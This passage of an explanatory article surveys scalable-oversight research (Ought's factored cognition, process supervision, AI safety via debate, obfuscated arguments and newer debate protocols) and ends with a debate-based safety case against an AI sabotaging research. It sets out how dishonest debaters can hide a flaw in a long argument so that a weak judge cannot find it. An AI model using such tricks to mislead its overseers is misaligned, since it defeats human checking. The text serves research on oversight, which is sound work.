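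He also argued that a few successful cases would not be enough. Factories and markets split up work well, but an alignment plan built on splitting has to handle every subproblem that comes up, and one that people can't split could ruin the result. An engineer who agreed with him described teams of ten who constantly had to explain things to each other, because the best fix for a laser problem might be a different algorithm. The engineer thought the project would collapse if they were replaced with 100 people who each spent a tenth of the time.

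Wei Dai, whose criticism had won a prize from Christiano in 2018, doubted that the analogy held. He argued that economic theory attributes most of the inefficiency of organizations to their members' conflicting interests, and that copies of one person would have no such conflicts. Wentworth answered that he had worked at startups where about 20 people shared a goal and still had plenty of coordination problems.

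Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, noted that a company has to teach its procedures to each new employee, while developers who use one model for every position need to work out a procedure only once and so can make it far more elaborate. Wentworth accepted this difference, but thought that if so much depended on it, researchers ought to make it central to their proposals and test it on people soon. Shah also noted that 100 rounds of amplification with two subquestions each would approximate an organization of 2¹⁰⁰ members, with strategies no human organization has. This didn't persuade Wentworth, because bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow.

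Stuhlmüller, of Ought, objected mainly to the format, because a deliberately one-sided rant leaves other people to correct the errors and write the balanced version. Another reply said that trading real-world examples for and against factorization was an endless game. Wentworth disagreed, arguing that existing organizations provide far more evidence than new experiments do, at far lower cost.

Shah had another reason not to read much into the experiments. Before anyone played the relay game, he predicted that one of its problems would take more than 50 times as long in relay as it would take him alone. He thought Ought had picked tasks where success would support a case for safety but failure would not count against the hypothesis. Amplification could still work at a much larger scale even if a small group of people failed at a hard textbook exercise.

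This is fair to Ought, and it weakens the relay and the film reviews as evidence against factored cognition. It also leaves the optimists with little evidence of their own. Ought's results rule out the easy version of the hypothesis, in which small groups with little practice can split up ordinary reading and programming tasks reliably and with little effort. They are much weaker evidence about thousands of identical workers following a procedure refined over years, because the largest arguments in the 2020 study had two levels and about four steps.

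### Supervising the process

Ought also tried to automate the splitting. In 2019 it trained GPT-2, an early language model, to split questions such as which of Ernest Rutherford's schools was founded last, and to look up the parts with Google. Ought reported that the system answered about 30% of questions correctly and called this weak initial evidence of promise.

By 2022 language models had improved enough for Ought to recast factored cognition as a way of building AI systems. That April, Stuhlmüller and his colleague Jungwon Byun published an essay titled "Supervise Process, not Outcomes". Instead of training a whole system on its final results, developers can assemble it from steps that people understand, and check those steps. Stuhlmüller thought systems built this way might be safer if they could scale as well as those trained on results. For example, nobody can wait decades to score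 forecasts about the distant future, so people have to judge them by their assumptions, evidence and reasoning. Ought also expected small, separate parts to have less room for extensive knowledge that people can't understand.

Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023), in *Iterated Decomposition*, tried this at Ought on questions about scientific papers. To find out what placebo a medical trial used, a simple program has a language model find the relevant section and then extract the answer. If the answer is wrong, a developer can check the intermediate results to see whether the model chose the wrong section or misread the right one, then fix that step, often by splitting it further. On papers the developers had not used for tuning, this method raised accuracy on placebos from 25% to 65%. Accuracy rose from 53% to 70% on questions about whether participants stuck to their treatment, and from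 38% to 69% on questions about language-processing research.

Those are large gains, but the developers always had the correct answers while they worked. They showed that splitting up a task makes a system easier to debug, but not that it helps people supervise work that nobody can check. Most of the improvement also came from helping models handle long documents, which later models have less trouble with. Reppert and colleagues expected that training on outcomes would eventually outperform supervising the process unless someone built much better tools for that supervision.

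Their review of earlier work cites a 2022 study by Press and colleagues, in which a language model got the overall question wrong about 40% of the time even when it had answered every subquestion correctly. The step that combines the pieces therefore needs checking too, as the judges of the China claim had found.

### Does splitting reveal how a model reasons?

Supervising the process works only if the steps a model writes down are the ones that produce its answer. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four sets. The model tested was built on the same base model as Anthropic's Claude 1.3. One question was whether the bands LostAlone and Guster had the same number of members. The model can reason through this in ordinary prose, a method usually called chain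 of thought. It can also write subquestions and answer them in the same text. Or separate copies can each count the members of one band without seeing the original question, which is the arrangement Ought had used with people.

The researchers planted mistakes in the written reasoning and recorded how often the final answer changed. A model that ignores its stated reasoning will give the same answer anyway. They also added misleading cues, such as a user suggesting a wrong answer, and measured how much accuracy fell.

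| Method | Accuracy | Answers that changed after planted mistakes | Change in accuracy with a misleading cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, after worked examples | 79.7% | n/a | −10.5 points |
| Chain of thought | 86.0% | 9.6% | −11.3 points |
| Subquestions in one text | 85.6% | 28.7% | −16.0 points |
| Subquestions for separate copies | 81.8% | 33.6% | −3.6 points |

Writing subquestions made the model rely more on its stated reasoning, but only the separate copies resisted the misleading cues. A copy asked only to count a band's members doesn't see the answer the user suggested. This isolation protects it from a misleading hint but also deprives it of useful context, much as the judges of the film reviews lacked the rest of the text. Separate copies were 4.2 points less accurate than chain of thought. On elementary science questions, they scored 85.7%, compared with 88.0% when the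 model answered directly.

The experiment tested one old model on questions with known answers and involved no human supervisors. Its results support a narrower claim than Ought's. Splitting up a task can make a model's reasoning more informative to readers, but it somewhat reduces accuracy. The experiment didn't test whether readers could then catch errors on questions beyond their own ability.

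### Splitting by expertise, and pieces that stay hard

Later work has divided supervision in other ways. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) considers tasks that go beyond any single expert's field. An expert may be unable to name the right answer but still able to rule out a wrong one. Suppose each question has K options and experts rule out one wrong option at random. A model that answers wrongly will then pick the ruled-out option with probability 1/(K − 1), so

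accuracy = 1 − (K − 1) × (share of answers that match the ruled-out option).

If a model picks the ruled-out option on 10% of four-option questions, its accuracy is about 70%. The paper derives an unbiased estimate of accuracy from labels that rule out an option, and combines it with a few ordinary labels. Developers can then measure a system without complete ground truth, if the experts are right about what they exclude. But the estimate is an average over many questions, so it can't show whether any particular answer is correct.

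Another proposal has models handle the subtasks they are confident about and send the rest to people. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) discusses this proposal. It describes summarizing books part by part as an early success for decomposition on a realistic task, but describes empirical testing of scalable oversight as limited.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) explains why the difficulty might persist however finely people split a task. Someone assessing whether a new AI system is secretly pursuing its own goals might ask the much smaller question of how relevant a particular experiment is, and experts may still disagree about the answer. The paper argues that splitting remains useful as long as each piece is easier to judge than the whole. Some steps in the film-review study had trouble meeting even that condition. Combining the uncertain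 judgments into one verdict is also hard when their errors are correlated, as with the voting copies in amplification.

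## Debate and the problem of obfuscated arguments

In Ought's film-review study, a true claim passed only if judges accepted every step of the argument for it. In debate, the judge settles a single step, and a model trained to win searches for that step. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018), the same year as iterated amplification.

### How a debate runs

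Two copies of a model, Alice and Bob, each answer the same question. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the side that gave the most true, useful information. The game is zero-sum, and the model learns by playing against itself, much as AlphaGo Zero learned Go. As in RLHF, a reward model can replace the human judge in most debates. After training, developers can skip the debate and use the model's opening answer.

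Suppose Alice and Bob are debating where a judge should go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them no longer expects another statement to change the judge's mind. Alice can't switch to Hawaii halfway through, because that would concede that Bali was a good enough answer to Alaska.

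A full comparison of flights, beaches, weather and every objection to every point would form a huge tree, with each statement branching into all the possible replies. A debate follows only one path down this tree, but that path is evidence about the rest because each side steers toward the opponent's weakest point. If Bob attacks the weakest claim he can find and fails, his other attacks would presumably have failed too. Similarly, a novice who can't evaluate a professional's Go move can still count the score at the end of a game between two professionals.

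Debate depends on the central claim of Irving and colleagues, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They treat whether this holds in each setting as an empirical question. If it is false for some kind of question, debate training rewards skillful lying. They also worry that judges might cling to their existing beliefs, and that one line of argument might not settle questions that depend on weighing many pieces of evidence.

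### A relative of amplification

Irving and his colleagues found debate while trying to better understand amplification. The tree of arguments in a debate closely resembles HCH, Christiano's imaginary tree of people consulting people, but the two debating models follow only one branch of it. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) similarly compares debate to Ought's factored cognition, since both leave a person with a piece small enough to handle.

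Debate differs from amplification mainly in who chooses the subquestions. In amplification, a person or a model trained on that person's examples chooses them. In debate, an opponent does, which helps when there are too many possibilities to go through. To find the best of a million destinations by comparing two at a time, an amplification tree needs 20 levels, while a debate needs two statements because Bob only has to name somewhere better than Alice's choice. *AI safety via debate* notes that amplification could gain the same advantage if the model that asks subquestions were trained to expose inconsistencies in the answers.

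### What a weak judge could decide

The best-known argument for debate comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. In this argument, the judge is replaced by an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, the usual definition of a feasible computation. This means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. The debaters are assumed to have unlimited computing power.

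Working alone, such a judge can solve the class of problems called P. If one model proposes a solution and the judge only checks it, as with a completed sudoku, the judge can solve every problem in NP. If two models debate for a polynomial number of turns and both play perfectly, the judge can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no time limit. One example is finding perfect play in a version of Go with a limit on the number of turns.

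Counting primes shows how little work the judge has to do. Suppose Alice claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. She has to say how many of them are no larger than 10, and she says five. Bob knows there are four, so he disputes that half. Alice splits it again, and the range keeps shrinking until the two disagree about a single number, which the judge tests. For a range of a billion numbers, this takes about 30 rounds. The judge only has to do some addition and test one number, though it could not count all the primes directly.

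Irving and colleagues called these results only analogies, and did not expect real models to solve every problem in PSPACE. The theorem gave reason to hope that a weak judge need not limit what a strong model can learn. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) supports this by showing that, for problems debate can decide, the number of places in the transcript the judge has to inspect grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. But the 2018 theorem assumes a judge who never makes mistakes and debaters who can compute anything, and the second assumption later caused the most trouble.

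### A judge that sees six pixels

Language models couldn't yet hold a debate in 2018, so the first experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Two debaters saw the whole digit, and one argued for the correct answer while the other argued for a wrong one. They took turns revealing one inked pixel at a time, and neither could misreport a pixel. The judge, a small neural network that had learned to recognize digits from a few random pixels, saw only the pixels they revealed.

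| Pixels revealed | Judge alone, random pixels | Debate, liar may change the lie | Debate, liar commits to one digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

People usually quote the figures in the last column, but these partly reflect an easier task. Without debate, the judge chose among ten digits, whereas a judge who knows both claims chooses between two. Irving and colleagues partly offset this by counting a win for the liar if any of the nine possible lies would have succeeded. In the third column the judge considered all ten digits, so the comparison is fairer, and debate added 11.5 points with four pixels and 15 with six. Most successful lies claimed an 8 or a 9, probably because the debaters couldn't reveal blank pixels, so an honest debater couldn't point out the white space where an 8 would have ink.

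The debaters searched for good moves with full access to the judge instead of learning to play, so the experiment approximated ideal debaters with nothing hidden from them. It supports the idea that an honest debater can guide a poorly informed judge, but it couldn't test what happens when the debaters themselves can't find the mistake.

### Physics debates between people

Beth Barnes, Christiano and others at OpenAI next tried debate with people as the two debaters and the judge. This was practical because a debate takes only three people, while simulating an amplification tree with 30 nodes takes 30, as Barnes explained in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan.

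*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes work from late 2019 in which debaters who knew physics well stood in for a very capable model, and the judges knew much less. The questions came from the book *Thinking Physics*, and included what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. The level stays the same, because a floating object displaces its own weight in water and the air weighs almost nothing, but people find this confusing. The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes, but free-form debates didn't work reliably even when smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on them.

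Dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions or pretended not to understand them, so the researchers divided debates into rounds. Each side stated a few claims, the other side objected, and the next round dealt with only one disputed claim. Whoever won the last round won the debate. A dishonest debater could then waste time by repeatedly choosing pointless claims, so the researchers deducted a small part of a debater's score for each choice. An honest debater regains the lost points on reaching a real mistake, but a dishonest debater whose opponent has made no mistake never does.

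Other tricks needed subtler rules. A debater could string together true claims that were misleading as a whole, so the researchers let the opponent dispute what the claims implied. Debaters could also gain by exaggerating their confidence. If something is 98% likely, a debater who says 99.99% looks better than an honest opponent 98% of the time. The researchers therefore scored stated probabilities with a rule that heavily penalizes confident errors.

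The hardest of these problems was ambiguity. In one debate about an iceberg with an air bubble, the dishonest side argued that once the air escaped, the iceberg would sink lower and displace more water, so the water would spill over. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice with its air. Under the first reading, the displacement did increase, and under the second, an increase would cause a spill. When challenged on either claim, the debater used the reading that made it true.

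Barnes and her colleagues answered with cross-examination. With AI debaters, developers can save a copy of each model when it makes a statement and question that copy later. The copy has no information about which part of the argument is being challenged, so it can't tailor the statement's meaning to the challenge. For human debaters, they proposed questioning a teammate who had seen the debate only up to that statement.

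In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class of problems where the proof of a correct "yes" can grow exponentially with the length of the question. This encouraged the ambitious hope that debate might reward a model for giving the right answer whenever an argument for it existed, however long, and a person could follow each step.

### The trick that no rule stopped

Barnes ran into the remaining problem while arguing both sides of a question about water squirting from two pipes. She was sure that without friction the water had to squirt equally far from both, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual-motion machine. But she could also use Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that one pipe would squirt farther. She was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't find the error.

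Barnes and Christiano named the problem of obfuscated arguments in *Debate update* (December 2020). An obfuscated argument is a long argument that reaches a false conclusion through a few faulty steps. Both debaters know the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows where the mistake is. The honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being false.

They illustrated it with RSA-2048, a number of 617 digits that is the product of two very large primes. Suppose the debate is about whether it has any prime factors besides itself. The honest debater can run a test that shows the number is not prime without revealing its factors, and can supply a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks some number X and makes two claims:

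1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor smaller than X.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor larger than X.

The example becomes exact if we count only factors up to the square root of RSA-2048. Exactly one of the two primes lies in that range, so exactly one of the claims is false. The dishonest debater chooses X so that each claim is equally likely to be the false one. The honest debater knows that one of them is wrong, but anyone who could reliably say which at every split could factor the number. Guessing would almost certainly fail, because it takes roughly a thousand splits to narrow the range to a single number, and the chance of guessing correctly every time is about 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

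The dishonest debater can also copy the honest reply and say that the proof of the test must contain a mistake somewhere.

Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would defeat debate, and offered it only as a simple illustration. The honest debater could explain that finding a mistake in a fairly short proof is much easier than factoring a huge number, so an opponent's failure to find a mistake would be good evidence that the proof is sound. Their real concern was arguments about ordinary subjects such as physics, where there is no such obvious difference between the two sides.

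### A recipe for hiding a mistake

The general method starts with an answer the debater must defend, true or false. The debater picks a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The claim should sound like something an honest debater would say, and it should matter enough that assuming it when it is false helps support the answer. The debater then argues that the claim is true and that it implies the answer, supporting each of these statements by the same method. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has made enough false assumptions that the wrong answer is easy to defend.

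In formal logic the trick can be made exact. Let F be the false answer and A any statement with a 50% chance of being true. The debater claims

(1) A, and
(2) if A, then F.

If A is true, claim 2 is false. If A is false, claim 1 is false and claim 2 is true, because logicians count an "if" statement as true whenever its condition is false. An opponent who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which claim to attack. The debater can then split each claim again, using a new statement with a 50% chance of being true. This gives four claims, exactly one of which is false. Ten rounds produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 claims, each with a 99.9% chance of being true.

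Suppose an argument has N steps, exactly one of them is wrong, and nobody has any hint where. Checking k different steps finds the flaw with probability

k / N.

If one step of a 1,000-step argument is flawed, ten checks have a 1% chance of finding it, and an even chance takes 500 checks. A debate normally ends at one step, so the honest side would expose the flaw in about one debate out of 1,000. The 2024 post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* reaches the same conclusion with a formal model. In that model, if one answer among many is wrong and neither debater knows which, the opponent has to check them all, so following one path no longer saves work.

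The odds are much better if a false conclusion requires many false steps. With m flaws, the chance of finding at least one is roughly

1 − (1 − m/N)ᵏ.

If 100 of the 1,000 steps are wrong, ten checks find a flaw about 65% of the time.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the difference. Suppose a claim holds if most of the published papers on a topic are correct and support it, and Alice says that two-thirds of them do. If the claim is false, she must be wrong about at least one-sixth of all the papers, so checking one of her supporting papers at random has at least a one-in-four chance of finding an error. But if she says that 50 out of 99 papers support the claim, a single error can reverse the result, and Bob may have to check all 50.

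### Why the judge can't tell the difference

Obfuscated arguments are hard to reject because honest arguments can also depend on long chains of steps that a few errors could ruin. A dishonest opponent can claim that an honest argument must contain a mistake without saying where. Honest and obfuscated arguments therefore look much the same to the judge, who sees a complicated argument that one debater trusts and the other doesn't.

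Checking a few steps hardly helps. Suppose the judge thinks a 1,000-step argument is equally likely to be honest or to contain one hidden flaw, then checks ten random steps and finds no flaw. An honest argument always passes this check and a flawed one passes 99% of the time, so the judge's confidence that the argument is honest rises only from 50% to about 50.3%.

The physics debates were like this. Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of two honest arguments, and with less than half of each tree complete, there were already around 30 claims. By the end of a branch, the debaters disagreed only slightly, at most about 100% versus 96%. A judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which the researchers thought was probably unreasonable to ask.

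One reader suggested that an honest debater who recognizes an obfuscated argument could start a debate about whether it is one. But the debater would have to persuade the judge, and might have only experience to go on. Someone who has solved many mechanics problems, for example, might sense that an approach is unnecessarily messy. Barnes told Filan that she could sometimes sense this in mechanics, but that in quantum physics she would be in the judge's position, with no idea what a reasonable argument looked like.

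A dishonest debater can do damage without convincing anyone. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes obfuscation as a way to force a draw. Barnes considered forced draws as worrying as losses, because a method that always ends in a draw provides no useful training signal.

There is little evidence that people can reliably construct obfuscated arguments. Irving and others had raised the theoretical problem years earlier. Barnes and Christiano added the observation that debaters could often create such arguments in ordinary language, apparently for every physics question they were studying. But Barnes said in the interview that they had constructed a number of these arguments and judged them by eye, without firmly establishing the result by experiment or systematically asking other experts to look for the flaws. She was pessimistic about debate anyway, but didn't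 think the work should necessarily convince others. The mathematical point doesn't depend on those trials, but any estimate of how often real questions allow such arguments does.

### The same limit on amplification

Barnes and Christiano thought obfuscation could also be an important limitation for amplification. A person who splits a question may produce subquestions that the model doesn't know how to answer. The resulting tree of subquestions can then give a wrong answer even though nearly every part of it is right. People can't always tell such a tree from a good one without expanding all of it, which training on the tree's answers was meant to avoid.

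They called the limitation quantitative. Debate may still help people verify arguments too long to check alone, but unless an argument can survive many errors, it has to be short enough for the debaters to search for a single flaw with the computation available in training. The earlier hope had been that clever models could search argument trees exponentially larger than anything they could write out.

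Debaters limited to polynomial time can establish only conclusions in the complexity class MA, named for Merlin and Arthur. Merlin supplies a proof of polynomial length, and Arthur checks it in polynomial time, using random choices. MA includes everything in NP and may include somewhat more, but researchers believe it is far smaller than PSPACE or NEXP. The proofs that made NEXP attractive are too long for Merlin to write down.

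If the debaters can write down the whole argument, most of the debate procedure becomes unnecessary. Both sides can submit their arguments in full, and a model trained to imitate a human checker can read every step. This may still be a useful form of oversight, though a much less powerful one than the 2018 theorem suggested.

The restriction matters outside complexity theory because experts often know things that they can't prove to a layperson step by step. Barnes gave Filan the example of a model that trusts a rule of thumb because it worked throughout training. In principle, the model could defend the rule by stating how well the rule did on each half of the training data, then on each quarter, and so on, while its opponent disputed the false figures. But an efficient model won't have kept those records, so neither debater could check the claims. Barnes and Christiano concluded that such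 knowledge needed a different approach, which became part of Christiano's next research program. Others kept working on the rules of debate. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025), for example, restricts debate to arguments that small errors don't overturn.

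## Debate protocols designed to defeat obfuscation

An obfuscated argument succeeds because the honest debater can't find the wrong step, even though they know there is one. Researchers have since designed one kind of debate in which every step is easy enough to check that any error can be found, and another that the honest debater can win without finding the error.

### Writing out every step

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) dropped the 2018 assumption that honest debaters have unlimited computing power. They treat a task as a procedure written in ordinary language, in which some steps need human judgment. One example is a review of the research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The steps are to search for studies, leave out any with clear methodological flaws, and analyze the rest statistically. To check the result,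 a person would have to go through every study.

In a debate, only one step needs checking:

1. Alice carries out the procedure and writes down every step. Wherever it needs human judgment, she predicts what a person would say.
2. Bob accepts the record or points to one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step. If it is correct, Alice's answer stands, and otherwise Bob wins.

The method is doubly efficient because it limits the work of both the debaters and the judge. If the procedure has T steps, the honest debater needs only slightly more than T steps of computation. The number of human judgments stays the same however long the procedure is.

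Extra computing power doesn't help a debater cheat. If Alice is honest, her record contains no wrong step for Bob to find, however long he searches. If she is lying, her record ends in the wrong answer, so at least one step doesn't follow from the ones before it. Bob can find that step by redoing the procedure, and Alice can't hide it because the record has a fixed length and Bob can check each line.

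People often disagree about things like methodological flaws, so a second version of the protocol has Alice predict probabilities. She might say there is a 75% chance that a rater would call a certain study flawed. If Bob objects, the judge puts the question to many raters, and Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%. The number of ratings doesn't depend on the length of the procedure, but it can still be enormous. It depends on K, which measures how far the final answer can shift when all the human judgments shift slightly. For K = 1, the published formula gives roughly 20 million ratings of the one disputed step. Constants in such proofs are rarely tuned for practical use, so this figure doesn't predict how many ratings a real debate would need.

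The main condition is that the debaters can write down a complete argument that people could check step by step. The debaters must also predict human judgments accurately, an assumption that Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede may overestimate AI systems. They leave open what happens when the human judgments are wrong.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* partly defends the main condition. Human judgment and AI reasoning are both computations, so under a standard hypothesis in computer science, a version of the AI's reasoning that people can check should be at most polynomially longer than the original. That can still be far too long, as in Barnes's example of a rule of thumb learned from the training data.

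### Testing Alice on a solved problem

Expanding only the disputed part of the record makes it shorter but brings obfuscation back. Suppose Alice can solve a problem in 1,000 steps, but each one takes another 1,000 steps to explain to a person. The full record has a million steps. If Alice explains only the step that Bob disputes, she writes 2,000, but she can now assert things in the short version that neither debater can check.

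*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explored a way to catch Alice. In the factoring example, Bob multiplies two large primes of his own and asks a fresh copy of Alice the same kind of question about the product. Because he knows the factors, he can prove when the copy's answer is wrong.

This works only if the copy can't distinguish Bob's test from a real question, and for some problems nobody can make up a suitable test. In a proof-of-work puzzle, for example, producing a puzzle together with its solution is as hard as solving one. A reader also pointed out that the copy could answer "I don't know". The researchers replied that they would need a way to show that the two problems were equally hard, but didn't know how to formalize this. They were already working on a different protocol.

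### Winning without finding the flaw

In prover–estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2025, Bob no longer has to say which step is wrong. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, assigns each one a probability of being true. Alice then picks a subclaim and bets that Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. They repeat this process on that subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge.

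Suppose Alice claims that a drug works and cites five trials. The claim holds if at least three of the trials are sound, and the judge can check one trial. Alice can earn points from Bob at three stages:

- Bob gives a probability p that the claim is true. If Alice has said it is true, she earns 0.36 × p on average.
- Bob estimates the chance of each combination of sound and flawed trials, which implies a new probability p′ for the claim. If Alice said that p was too low, she earns 0.6 × (p′ − p).
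- Alice picks a trial to which Bob gave probability s, and the judge checks it. If she said that s was too low, she earns 1 − s when the trial is sound and loses s when it is flawed.

If she says that a probability is too high, the signs reverse. Whatever Alice earns, Bob loses.

| Situation | Bob's first estimate | Consistency check | Judge's check | Alice's average total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
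| True claim, Bob honest | 0.36 | 0 | 0 | 0.36 |
| True claim, Bob says 20%, then admits the trials are sound | 0.072 | 0.48 | 0 | 0.552 |
| True claim, Bob says 20% and keeps up the lie | 0.072 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.552 |
| False claim, flaws that nobody can locate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| True claim that needs all five trials, Bob lies | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

When the claim is true and all five trials are sound, Bob does best by saying so. If he rates the claim only 20% likely, he must either contradict himself at the next stage or rate at least one sound trial at 52% or lower. In the second case, Alice wins by betting against his rating.

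In the fourth row, three of the trials are flawed and neither debater knows which. Bob rates the claim at 0% and each trial at 40%. Those numbers are right on average, so Alice gains nothing by betting against any of them, and Bob defeats the argument without identifying a flawed trial.

### The stability condition

The last row shows the protocol's tradeoff. The claim is true, but it depends on all five trials being sound, and Bob does better by lying about them. He says that exactly one trial is flawed and that it could be any of them, which lets him rate the whole claim at 0% while rating each trial at 80%. He then loses only 0.2 from the judge's check, less than the 0.36 he would lose by telling the truth.

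To exclude such cases, the honest prover needs a stable argument. Suppose each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being judged wrongly. The argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε,

probability that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε,

even when the errors tend to occur together. With five trials, the expected number of errors is at most 5ε. Overturning a claim that needs three sound trials takes three errors, which can happen with probability at most 5ε/3, so ρ is 5/3. When all five trials must be sound, one error is enough and ρ is 5.

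The rewards in the example follow from ρ = 5/3, since 0.6 is 1/ρ and 0.36 is 1/ρ². If the developers set ρ to 5 instead, Bob would no longer gain from his lie in the last row, but the reward guaranteed to an honest Alice would fall from 0.36 to 0.04. For an argument with d levels of subclaims, the guaranteed reward is 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, and training needs on the order of ρᵈ debates to get a useful signal. If ρ is 4 and there are five levels, that is about 1,000 debates. If the opponent instead picked one of ten subclaims at random at each level, training would need about 100,000.

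### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem has two parts. Completeness means that an honest prover that has a stable argument and the right answer to every subclaim earns at least the guaranteed reward against any estimator, however powerful. Soundness means that for every prover there is an estimator, using moderately more computation than the prover, that can keep the prover's average reward for lying close to zero. Soundness doesn't require stability. If only unstable arguments are available, the protocol rejects the true ones along with the false ones.

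Under these conditions, if Alice settles on a strategy and Bob then responds to it, Alice answers almost all questions correctly once neither can do much better by changing strategy. Developers could also tell from her average reward whether training had worked. But the guarantee covers the average over many questions, so a judge can still be wrong about any one of them.

The proof shows that a good estimator exists but doesn't give a practical way to train one. It constructs the estimator by repeatedly correcting errors that Alice could exploit, and each correction uses the true answers, which would take exponential computation to obtain. The estimator's size also grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each level.

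That factor, 2^(3q), is about 33,000 for five subclaims and about a billion for ten. Alice therefore can't make an argument stable just by citing a hundred studies at once. She has to group them into levels, and each level reduces the guaranteed reward.

Bob also has to know roughly what Alice knows. In the proof, he can draw on Alice's abilities, which corresponds to training two copies of one model. Irving said in an online discussion of the paper that if Alice were a stronger or very different model, she could make arguments that Bob couldn't defend against. The protocol is meant to handle a large capability gap between the debaters and the judge, but it doesn't allow for one between the debaters.

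The main theorem in the first version was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three researchers who joined the project later found and fixed the error, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues published the corrected proof in July 2026. The team still lists training language models with the protocol as an open problem. They suggest giving the two debaters different jobs, asking for explicit probabilities, and updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always faces an opponent adapted to her.

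### Barnes's objection

Barnes responded to the 2025 version in the same discussion. She was impressed by the technical work but didn't think it should substantially change anyone's mind about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She also found the title's claim of avoiding obfuscation a bit misleading.

Jacob Pfau of the UK government's AI Security Institute asked why. He suggested that even if Barnes had already known that obfuscation need only threaten completeness, the result should be significant news to most people who followed the problem. Barnes replied that she had always considered it a completeness problem, since anyone can get soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. She said the difficulty in 2020 was distinguishing a certain class of honest arguments from dishonest ones that look the same, and she didn't think the new protocol solved the original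 examples.

The theorem supports her on this point, since the protocol can't distinguish true claims from false ones when the arguments are unstable. But someone has to recognize suspicious arguments to ignore them. Unlike earlier recursive protocols, prover–estimator debate removes the incentive to make such arguments without anyone having to recognize them, while still rewarding stable arguments.

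The protocol's value depends on how many honest arguments are stable, which nobody has measured. Long chains of reasoning do badly. If 30 steps must all be right, ρ is 30, and arranging the steps in a tree barely helps, because five levels of pairs give 2⁵ = 32. The physics arguments from 2019 may well have been long chains. Claims supported by many separate observations do better. Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in a form that software can check, leaving the protocol to handle empirical ones.

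Some questions fit neither category. Pfau proposed asking whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, when only the debaters can see the proof. A dishonest debater could describe a different correct proof, so the honest one would have to argue about which proof is more natural. Pfau said it was unclear what would count as independent evidence in that case.

Barnes and Pfau agreed on the need for experiments. Pfau thought that studies since 2020 had been too weak in various ways to detect obfuscation. Barnes wanted to test whether well-trained, well-informed judges who engage deeply with each debate reach the right answer very reliably. Beating a baseline by a statistically significant margin is a lower standard, and it encourages researchers to run many cheap, shallow debates.

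### Spot checks without an opponent

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) question whether a second debater is necessary. They object that debate needs two equally capable models, proper incentives for both, and honesty from at least one of them. They instead use a single untrusted model that has to prove its result to a much weaker checker.

An earlier result shows that this can't work for every computation that relies on human judgments. If one wrong judgment can change the answer, the checker has to verify every judgment. Chen and colleagues therefore consider computations whose answer stays the same when a small fraction of the judgments are wrong. If more than 1% are wrong, for instance, 300 random checks will find an error about 95% of the time, however many judgments there are.

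The model could still cheat by changing the questions put to the human, since later questions may depend on earlier answers. The protocols make the model commit to its record before it learns which entries the checker will inspect. The model must also prove that it derived the questions correctly. The protocols require an exact description of the computation, which a loose argument in ordinary language doesn't provide.

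A single model can replace the two debaters only when the argument can tolerate some errors. People might create that tolerance by rephrasing a question or asking several judges, though this won't help if the judges share a bias.

*Debate is efficient with your time* improves a different part of the theory by reducing how much the judge must read. One debater writes out the judge's own calculation and the other points to a mistake, so the judge can settle a calculation of about a million elementary operations by reading only 23 bits. But the debaters have unlimited computing power, so they can always find the mistake, and obfuscation never arises.

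### What a safety case would also need

Even a perfect protocol would be only part of the argument that a system is safe to use. Marie Buhl, Pfau and colleagues set out the rest in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs concerns a slightly superhuman AI that does research inside an AI company. The AI works in an isolated data center for perhaps 12 hours, sends out a report like a research paper, and is then reset. The main danger they consider is that it sabotages the research.

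Besides a protocol that resists obfuscation, the following must hold:

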